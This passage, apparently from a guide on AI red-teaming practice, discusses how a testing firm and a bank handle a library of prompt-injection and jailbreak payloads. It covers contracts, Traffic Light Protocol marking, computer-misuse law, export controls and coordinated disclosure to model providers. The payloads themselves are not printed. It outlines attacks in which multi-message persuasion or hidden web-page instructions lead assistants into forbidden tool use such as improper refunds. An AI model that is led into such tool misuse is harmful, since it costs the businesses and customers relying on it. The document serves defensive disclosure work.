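### Terms for the handover

The bank and the firm might agree on the following terms, with the figures and names open to negotiation.

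1. The firm will give the library only to the six bank employees named in the annex. The bank may change a name by writing to the firm.
2. The recipients may use the payloads only to test, repair and monitor the bank's own assistant. They may not send them to any other organisation's system.
3. The bank will not pass a payload to anyone else, except to report a flaw to those who can fix it or to obey the law. It will tell the firm first unless the law forbids this.
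4. The bank will encrypt the files and keep them where the system records every opening and no general search tool can find them. It will protect the logs of retests in the same way.
5. Neither side will put a payload into an outside AI service, apart from the model under test, without the other's written consent. Neither will use an account whose terms allow the service to train on the payloads.
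6. The firm keeps whatever rights it has in the payloads and may reuse its methods. It may not reuse the bank's confidential information. The bank may use its 210 payloads until they expire, even if it changes testing firms.
7. Each entry expires after 12 months unless both sides renew it. The bank will delete expired entries within 30 days and confirm this in writing. Backup copies will follow within 90 days.
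8. Either side will telephone the other within 24 hours of suspecting a leak and give the reference numbers affected.
9. Each side will pay for losses that its own breach of these terms causes the other, up to £1 million. The limit does not apply to deliberate misuse.

Clause 3 needs its exception because an ordinary confidentiality clause could stop the bank from warning the model provider. Clause 5 needs one because the model under test is itself an outside AI service, and each regression test sends it the payloads.

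The words "whatever rights it has" in clause 6 are deliberately cautious because a court might not recognise copyright in a two-line prompt, and the firm has no claim to the text of a public payload it found. The firm's promise not to reuse confidential information protects the bank better than a claim to own the text.

No clause can guarantee deletion, because nobody can prove that an employee did not photograph the screen. The liability clause also gives less protection than it appears to if a criminal uses one of the transferable payloads against another company. That company is not a party to the contract, and the bank and the firm may both argue that the criminal found the payload independently.

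Decoys make a leak easier to detect. The firm adds invented payloads to each recipient's copy, each containing an order number that appears nowhere else. If one of those numbers turns up in a conversation with the live assistant, the bank knows that the library has leaked and whose copy it was. One decoy is too few, since a thief who tries ten entries at random from a file of 211 has only about a 5% chance of picking it. With 20 decoys among the 210 real payloads, the chance of picking at least one is about 60%. The firm should give the decoys high success rates, because a sensible thief would start with the best attacks. The bank should leave the decoys out of its regression results.

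### Traffic Light Protocol markings

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains the Traffic Light Protocol. The current version, *TRAFFIC LIGHT PROTOCOL (TLP)* (2022), is meant to encourage people to share sensitive information by specifying how far recipients may pass it on.

A document marked RED is for named recipients only. Recipients of an AMBER document may share it with people in their organisation and with their clients, if those people need to know, according to the encyclopedia entry *System for classifying sensitive information*. AMBER+STRICT allows the same sharing inside the organisation but not with clients. GREEN allows sharing within a community, and CLEAR sets no limit.

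AMBER is riskier for a payload library than it sounds, because recipients can share the files with their clients. The definitions reproduced in *Traffic Light Protocol* treat anyone who receives cyber security services from the recipient as a client, and AMBER includes clients by default so that they can protect themselves. Suppose the bank gives an AMBER file to the company that monitors its network. That company may have 30 other clients, some of them banks, and it can pass the file to any of them with a need to know. GREEN allows still wider sharing, within a community that can include every cyber security practitioner in a country.

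The bank could mark its 60 specific payloads AMBER+STRICT and any notes on the 30 withheld ones RED. The contract should name version 2.0 of the protocol, because version 1.0, described in FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, had only four colours and treated any other label, including AMBER+STRICT, as invalid.

That earlier text describes the colours as "expected sharing boundaries to be applied by the recipient(s)", so their main weakness is that they rely on recipients to follow them. A label cannot encrypt a file, block an email or override a court order to produce the document. It also covers only who may see the information, not how they may use it. An engineer on a RED list who tried a payload on a rival bank's assistant might not breach the marking, so the bank sharing the payload still needs the clause on permitted use. If it wants a penalty for ignoring a label, it has to put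 that in the contract too.

### The law on supplying attack tools

The testers had permission to attack the bank's assistant, but sharing the payloads afterwards is a separate act, and many countries have laws against supplying hacking tools.

Much of this law comes from Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty. The article requires members to criminalise acts including the production, sale or distribution of a device or computer program designed or adapted primarily to commit a hacking offence. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters debated at length how to treat dual-use tools, which have both lawful and criminal uses, and settled on the word "primarily" as a compromise. Prosecutors could hardly ever have proved an offence limited to tools made exclusively for crime, but if the offence had covered every tool, only the supplier's intention would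 have separated a crime from ordinary business.

Article 6 also requires an intention that somebody will use the tool to commit an offence, and it excludes tools for authorised testing. Emailing a file counts as distribution, so the firm relies on its honest purpose and the bank's authorisation. A signed contract and a list of recipients make both much easier to show.

It is less clear that a paragraph of English is a "device". The report's examples are viruses and programs that gain access to computers. Article 6 also covers passwords and "similar data" that give access to a system, and a payload that reliably opens other customers' records has much the same effect as a password. But the Council of Europe says that merely sending an email or file to a system is not access. The refund payloads may also fall outside Article 6 because it covers tools for illegal access, interception and interference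 with data or systems, whereas computer fraud comes under Article 8.

British law is broader. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act applies to any "article", including "any program or data held in electronic form", and a text prompt in a file is plainly data. Supplying an article, or even offering to, is an offence if the supplier intends it to be used for one of the Act's main offences or believes that it is likely to be. The maximum sentence is two years.

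The supplier's beliefs therefore matter more than the file's contents. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Computer Misuse Act*, says that mere suspicion of misuse is not enough. It tells prosecutors to consider what thought the supplier gave to who would use the article, and contrasts a closed, vetted list of security professionals with open posting. The bank's annex of six names is such a list. The guidance also tells prosecutors to ask whether the article is on wide commercial sale and has a substantial installed base. These questions suit payloads badly, because a payload written last week for one bank would fail both. The CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) argues that only a change in the law could reassure researchers.

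In Britain, the Crown Prosecution Service suggests that prosecutors also consider the Fraud Act, which could apply to the refund payloads. Making or supplying articles for use in fraud carries up to ten years in prison. Possessing such an article can bring five years, although possession alone is not an offence under section 3A. An employee who takes the file home intending to use it to get refunds could therefore commit a crime before using any of the payloads. The firm's honest purpose should protect it, and the inventory should record that purpose beside each refund payload.

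Section 202c of the German criminal code is narrower than section 3A. It bans preparing certain data offences by making, obtaining or passing on access codes, or "computer programs" whose purpose is to commit such an offence. Those who challenged it included the head of a penetration-testing firm and a lecturer who gave students scanning tools. In *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), Germany's constitutional court declined to take up their complaints because it found that the law did not threaten the work they described.

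The Bundesverfassungsgericht held that a program falls under the section only if its developer meant it for crime and this intention shows outwardly, for example in its design or advertising. Being suitable for crime, even especially suitable, is not enough. With the consent of whoever controls the system, testers may obtain and pass on real malware for a test. They risk breaking the law if they give it to people they cannot assume to be trustworthy, while expecting and accepting that some may use it illegally. The court advised the testing firm to reduce any remaining risk by documenting its procedures and the client's approval.

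A text prompt is probably not a "computer program" under section 202c, and the court stressed that judges may not stretch a criminal law beyond its wording. A script that sends all the payloads automatically is a program, but by the court's reasoning it should be lawful if it is meant for authorised testing.

German industry is less confident. The car makers' association VDA says in *Anpassung des Strafrechts bzgl. der Durchführung von Cybersecuritytests* (2026) that even specialists hired to test vehicles risk prosecution. It wants liability to no longer depend solely on the consent of whoever is entitled to give it. As with the Iowa courthouse, the company that pays for a test may not be the one entitled to consent to it. Germany's computer science society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), has criticised section 202c since 2007.

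The governing parties have promised researchers more legal certainty, but the justice ministry was still examining how to provide it, according to heise online's *Hacker Paragraph*. An earlier draft law, which parliament never passed, would have left section 202c unchanged, as Kipker pointed out in *The new cybercriminal law*.

### Export controls

Sending a file across a border may also raise questions about export controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 states coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, has covered "intrusion software" since 2013. Roughly, this means software designed to evade monitoring or defeat a computer's protections, and then either take or change data or make a program run instructions from outside.

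A payload can have a similar effect by getting past a filter and making the assistant follow a stranger's instructions. But the list defines software as programs, meaning instructions a computer can execute, and an English paragraph is more naturally described as input to a program. The controls also mainly target products that create, deliver or command intrusion software, and exclude software in the public domain. The 150 public payloads therefore appear to fall outside the controls, and the other 90 probably do too.

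A tool that writes payloads, adapts them to the replies and sends them automatically is closer to what the controls describe. Each country applies the list through its own law, with its own exceptions. Letting someone abroad open a file can count as exporting it. If the testing firm is American and two of the bank's six recipients work in India, the bank should ask an export lawyer before it gives them access to the hosted service.

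## Telling the model provider and others affected

Thirty of the bank's 240 payloads also worked on the imaginary shoe shop's assistant, which shared little with the bank's assistant except the provider's model. Real companies use that model too, and some of them probably have the same weakness without knowing it. But the bank paid for the report and wants to keep it confidential, because the findings could embarrass it or turn up in a lawsuit.

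Keeping quiet would also make more work for the bank's engineers, who can't repair the model and would have to keep building workarounds for a flaw that the provider might be able to fix for every customer. The provider doesn't need the bank's name, refund rules or customer data to fix it, so most of the conflict disappears if the testers can describe the flaw without them.

### Finding out whose flaw it is

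Testers can locate a flaw by changing part of the system and running the payload again.

| The attack still works when | The flaw is probably in | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| A different assistant uses the same model | The model or the provider's filters | Model provider |
| The bank's assistant uses a different model | The bank's instructions, documents or tools, or a habit that many models share | The bank, and perhaps both providers |
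| A script sends the request to the refund tool without any model | The refund tool | The bank |
| A different assistant, on another model, uses the same search product | The search product | Its vendor, though customers may have to install the update |

The shoe shop assistant is a good test only if the firm built it independently of the other assistant. If both use the same open-source library to connect the model to its tools, the fault may be in the library, and the firm would be reporting it to the wrong company. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the model or the provider's filter failed, but this matters less because the provider can investigate both.

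Many attacks depend on two faults, one in the model and one in the tool it uses. A date check in a bank's refund tool protects the bank's money, but the model may still misapply the refund policy, and another company's tool without that check may still pay. The provider therefore needs to know about the model's fault even after the bank has closed its own finding.

### How coordinated disclosure works

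In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it and agrees with them on a date for telling others. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) traces the practice in computer security back about 30 years. The main international standard is ISO/IEC 29147, and Security Boulevard's *Don't Be Ignorant of ISO/IEC 29147* (2021) explains its three main roles. A reporter, usually the finder, sends the information, a vendor verifies and repairs the flaw, and a coordinator acts as an intermediary if needed.

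A contents list from DIN, the German standards body, gives the stages as preparation, receipt, verification, remediation, release and post-release. For the bank's 30 payloads, they might work like this:

1. The provider sets up a reporting channel before anyone needs it.
2. The testing firm sends an encrypted report, and the provider acknowledges it.
3. The provider reproduces the attack.
4. Its engineers develop a filter or retrain the model.
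5. The provider releases the repair and, if customers need to act, publishes an advisory telling them what to do.
6. The provider checks whether the repair holds.

Everyone keeps the details private under an embargo until the agreed date. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the vendor's work between receiving a report and publishing the remedy. ISO (2018) says coordination is especially important when a flaw affects several vendors. ISO marked the standard for revision in September 2025.

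The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. It runs VINCE, an online platform for reporting software flaws, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes CERT/CC's 121-page guide, which explains who should take part in disclosure and what to do when difficulties arise. A tester whose report gets no answer can ask a coordinator to approach the vendor.

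Reporters often set a date after which they will publish even if the vendor has not finished a fix. Jeremy Stanley handles vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, which allow an embargo of at most 90 days. Stanley wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (April 2026) that the projects' processes were "bursting at the seams" because so many reports were arriving.

A fixed disclosure deadline makes most sense when there will be a patch. A model provider may be able to block one wording of an attack for all its customers within hours, in which case a 90-day deadline is too long. But reducing the underlying weakness may have to wait for the next model, which could take more than 90 days. The tester and the provider may also disagree about whether reducing the attack's success rate from 14% to 2% counts as a fix.

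Without a deadline, a provider can delay indefinitely. A sensible compromise is to set dates for replies and reviews, and to decide at each review how much to publish.

### The proposal for standard flaw reports

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. It found that 36% of the companies had no public reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. About a third of the policies that did mention AI gave no timetable for a response.

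*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and others, 2025) proposes standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that accept more kinds of flaw, and shared channels for sending reports to every affected provider. HackerOne cites the paper in support of its safe harbour for AI research. An overlapping team has since built a reporting system along these lines, described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), after surveying 12 existing systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations.

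The survey shows why a standard form would help. One organisation's form has 53 fields and another's has seven. Most forms have a field for the model's name but not for how the user reached it, although developers told the team that they need the version and the access route to fix a flaw. Only two forms have a field for whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, which a recipient would want to know first. The team also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

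The FLARE-AI form has six required fields and up to 30 in total. The reporter first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form gives advice on the proper authorities and the report ends there. Otherwise, the reporter can download the report or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The file is machine-readable, so a recipient's software can sort it by model or type of flaw. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which Meta might subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models.

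The definition of a flaw matters as much as the form. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* defines a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Under that definition, a provider could exclude many jailbreaks by calling them expected. Piao and colleagues found seven companies that rejected AI reports for roughly this reason. Longpre and colleagues instead define a flaw as anything that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition covers the refund attack, whatever the provider expected its model to do.

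There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI gets flaws repaired sooner. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, and the team used their comments to improve the form but left the effects on reporting rates and repair times to future research. The automatic distribution list can include public incident databases, so commissioned testers should be careful with it. The bank's testers should select only the provider at first and add other recipients later.

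### What the main providers accept

The large providers generally separate security flaws, for which they may pay, from jailbreaks and harmful content. Piao and colleagues found 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, and only three accepted them. Their paper quotes Google's reasons, which are that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that complete mitigation may be infeasible. The first reason does not fit the bank well, because a customer who talks the assistant into an improper refund takes the bank's money from within his own session.

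Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that Google wants people to report content problems through the feedback function in its products, which records the user context and model version that its safety teams need. This works for someone using Google's own chatbot, but a bank that uses the model through an API may have no such function.

OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that may not count as security flaws. It also runs campaigns for invited testers, such as the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer five biological safety questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of requests. Anthropic also has a public bounty, with rules dated May 2026, for ordinary security flaws. Microsoft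 investigates some harmful content but gives it no severity rating.

| Channel | What it accepts | Jailbreaks | Secrecy or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Out of scope, but welcome by email | Tell no third party about a flaw before Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Anthropic, invited programme | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | Up to $35,000 each | Non-disclosure agreement, which covers even repaired jailbreaks |
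| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, abuse of accounts | Out of scope, except in invited campaigns | The launch announcement gives none |
| Google, AI reward programme | Attacks that change a victim's account or leak data, for up to $20,000 | Out of scope; use product feedback | Allows publication, according to Longpre and colleagues |
| Microsoft | Attacks that expose another user's data or misuse their privileges | In or out of scope depending on content and context | The severity guide gives none |

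The labels that bug bounty programs use for attacks can mislead testers. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google excludes "prompt injections" but accepts attacks that modify a victim's account. Some prompt injections do modify accounts, so testers should describe an attack's effect before they name the technique.

OpenAI accepts a report of an attack in which hostile text hijacks someone's agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. The threshold keeps engineers from spending time on flukes, but it measures harm poorly. If 1,000 customers' agents read a web page with a hidden instruction that works 14% of the time, about 140 agents will follow it.

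The secrecy terms cause more trouble for a hired tester than the scope does. The bank is also a third party here, so a tester relying on Anthropic's bounty rules would have to wait for written confirmation before reporting a security flaw to the bank. The rules put jailbreaks out of scope, so it is unclear whether this requirement covers them. The invited programme is stricter, and a firm that submitted the bank's findings there might need Anthropic's consent to discuss them with the bank. Reporters must also be the "rightful author" of the work and grant Anthropic full rights to use the report, including by sharing details with third parties. If the bank owns the report, the firm can't grant those rights without the bank's agreement.

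OpenAI requires people who send it an encrypted report of a security incident to share the information without conditions. A tester therefore can't send the bank's name on condition that OpenAI keeps it secret, and should leave the name out.

Reporting addresses change too. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* and its later bounty rules give different email addresses for jailbreaks. Anthropic has also closed an older disclosure programme and redirected reports to the bounty. The firm should check the address on the day it sends its report.

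### A clause to agree before testing

An ordinary confidentiality clause could forbid notifying the provider, so the bank and the firm should settle this before the test, when nobody knows what the testers will find. They might agree the following terms.

1. A flaw is "shared" if the attack works on a system that contains none of the bank's own instructions, documents or code.
2. The firm will tell the bank within one working day of confirming a shared flaw, and attach a draft notice.
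3. The bank has five working days to remove anything that identifies it. It may take ten more to finish its own repair. It may not otherwise change or stop the notice.
4. The firm will send the notice to the company that can repair the flaw. The notice will contain the payload, the model version and settings, and the numbers of attempts and successes, all from the firm's own test system.
5. The notice will not contain the bank's name, instructions, documents, logs or customer data.
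6. If the bank objects or does not reply, the firm will send the notice when the bank's time runs out. If criminals are already using the attack, the firm may send it immediately and will tell the bank the same day.
7. If the recipient does not acknowledge the notice within five working days, the firm may take it to CERT/CC or another coordinator.
8. The firm may accept the recipient's usual terms for using a report, but no term that would stop it from talking to the bank. Any reward goes to the bank.
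9. Neither side will publish a payload. They will review the case 30 and 90 days after the notice. After the second review, either may publish a description that does not identify the bank.

Clause 4 has the firm report to the provider because the firm holds the evidence and can send conversations from the shoe shop's account instead of the bank's. This gives the bank only limited anonymity, because the provider gave permission for the test and can probably guess who the client was. The clause does more to hide the bank's name from anyone the provider forwards the report to.

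The bank's lawyers will probably object to clause 6 because it lets a contractor overrule its client. Their strongest argument is that a client who fears these notices may commission narrower tests, or none, leaving the flaw undiscovered. But if the bank can veto the notice, then whether other companies using the model are warned is up to a business that has no duty to them. The time limit is a fair compromise, because the bank can protect its identity and repair its own assistant first. If the bank still insists on a veto, the firm must decide whether to accept the work on those terms.

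### A timetable for the 30 payloads

The 30 payloads are variants of five techniques, so the firm prepares five notices. Anthropic, for example, asks for one flaw per report and pays one bounty for several flaws with the same cause.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The firm confirms that the 30 payloads work on the shoe shop's assistant |
| Tuesday 2 March | The bank receives the five draft notices |
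| Tuesday 9 March | The bank finishes its check and deletes a reference to its 30-day refund rule |
| Wednesday 10 March | The firm sends the notices to the provider |
| Wednesday 17 March | If the provider has not replied by the end of the day, the firm may go to a coordinator |
| Friday 9 April | First review, with a retest |
| Tuesday 8 June | Second review, with another retest and a decision on publication |

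Five working days is a reasonable time to wait for an acknowledgement, since Anthropic promises one within three. If the bank bought the model through a cloud company, the firm should ask that company whether it forwards reports to the model's developer or expects a separate notice.

For the April retest, the firm runs each payload 59 times against the shoe shop. The 1,770 conversations cost about £53. Suppose the provider has added a filter, and 22 payloads now fail every time while eight still work. At 95% confidence, each of the 22 could still have a success rate of almost 5%. But the firm has much less reason to withhold them, and can give the bank their text for its regression tests. The firm keeps the other eight secret. The provider says it will deal with them in its next model, which has no release date.

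The firm suspects one of the five techniques would also work on another provider's model, but it has no permission to test this. It can send that provider a description and offer to run a test. Anthropic's rules expressly allow researchers to report similar flaws to other organisations. The firm can also use the technique in authorised tests for its other clients, since its contract with the bank lets it reuse its methods.

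### Whether to publish

By June, the provider knows about the flaw but most of its customers do not. The best argument for publication is that it lets those customers protect themselves without waiting for the next model. If a shop learns that its assistant can be persuaded to misuse a tool, it can add a check to the tool that afternoon. Publication also gives the provider a reason to finish the repair, since customers will ask about it.

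Too much secrecy also harms research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reported that researchers disagreed about whether to notify companies first and whether to release findings, methods or prompts. Some shared results only with close contacts, which made the work harder to reproduce and delayed disclosure of the most sensitive findings. The evidence came from informal discussions among people who do this work, so it does not show how common the problem was.

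The case against publication is that eight of the payloads still work. A skilled attacker may be able to rebuild an attack from a good description, and small companies that never read security advisories will be the last to add the check. Publication could also expose the bank if it recently announced hiring this firm.

These objections are much stronger against publishing the payload than against publishing a warning. The firm could release the following without giving anyone a working attack:

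- the class of attack and its effect
- the model versions tested, with dates
- the numbers of attempts and successes
- whether the provider has responded, and what a retest found
- what companies that use the model can do for themselves

The notice might read: "Between March and June 2027, persuasion over several messages led assistants built on this model to make tool requests that their written rules forbade. The provider has reduced the problem but not removed it. Every tool should check its own rules before it acts." The notice should leave out the story the testers told the assistant, the order of the messages and any sample sentence. A colleague who hasn't seen the payloads can spend a day trying to rebuild one from the draft, using the shoe shop. If the colleague succeeds, the firm should cut the draft further.

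The firm can also publish a hash of each payload, adding a long random string before hashing so that nobody can confirm a guess at the payload. If someone later disputes the finding, the firm can show a neutral expert the payload and the string to check against the hash.
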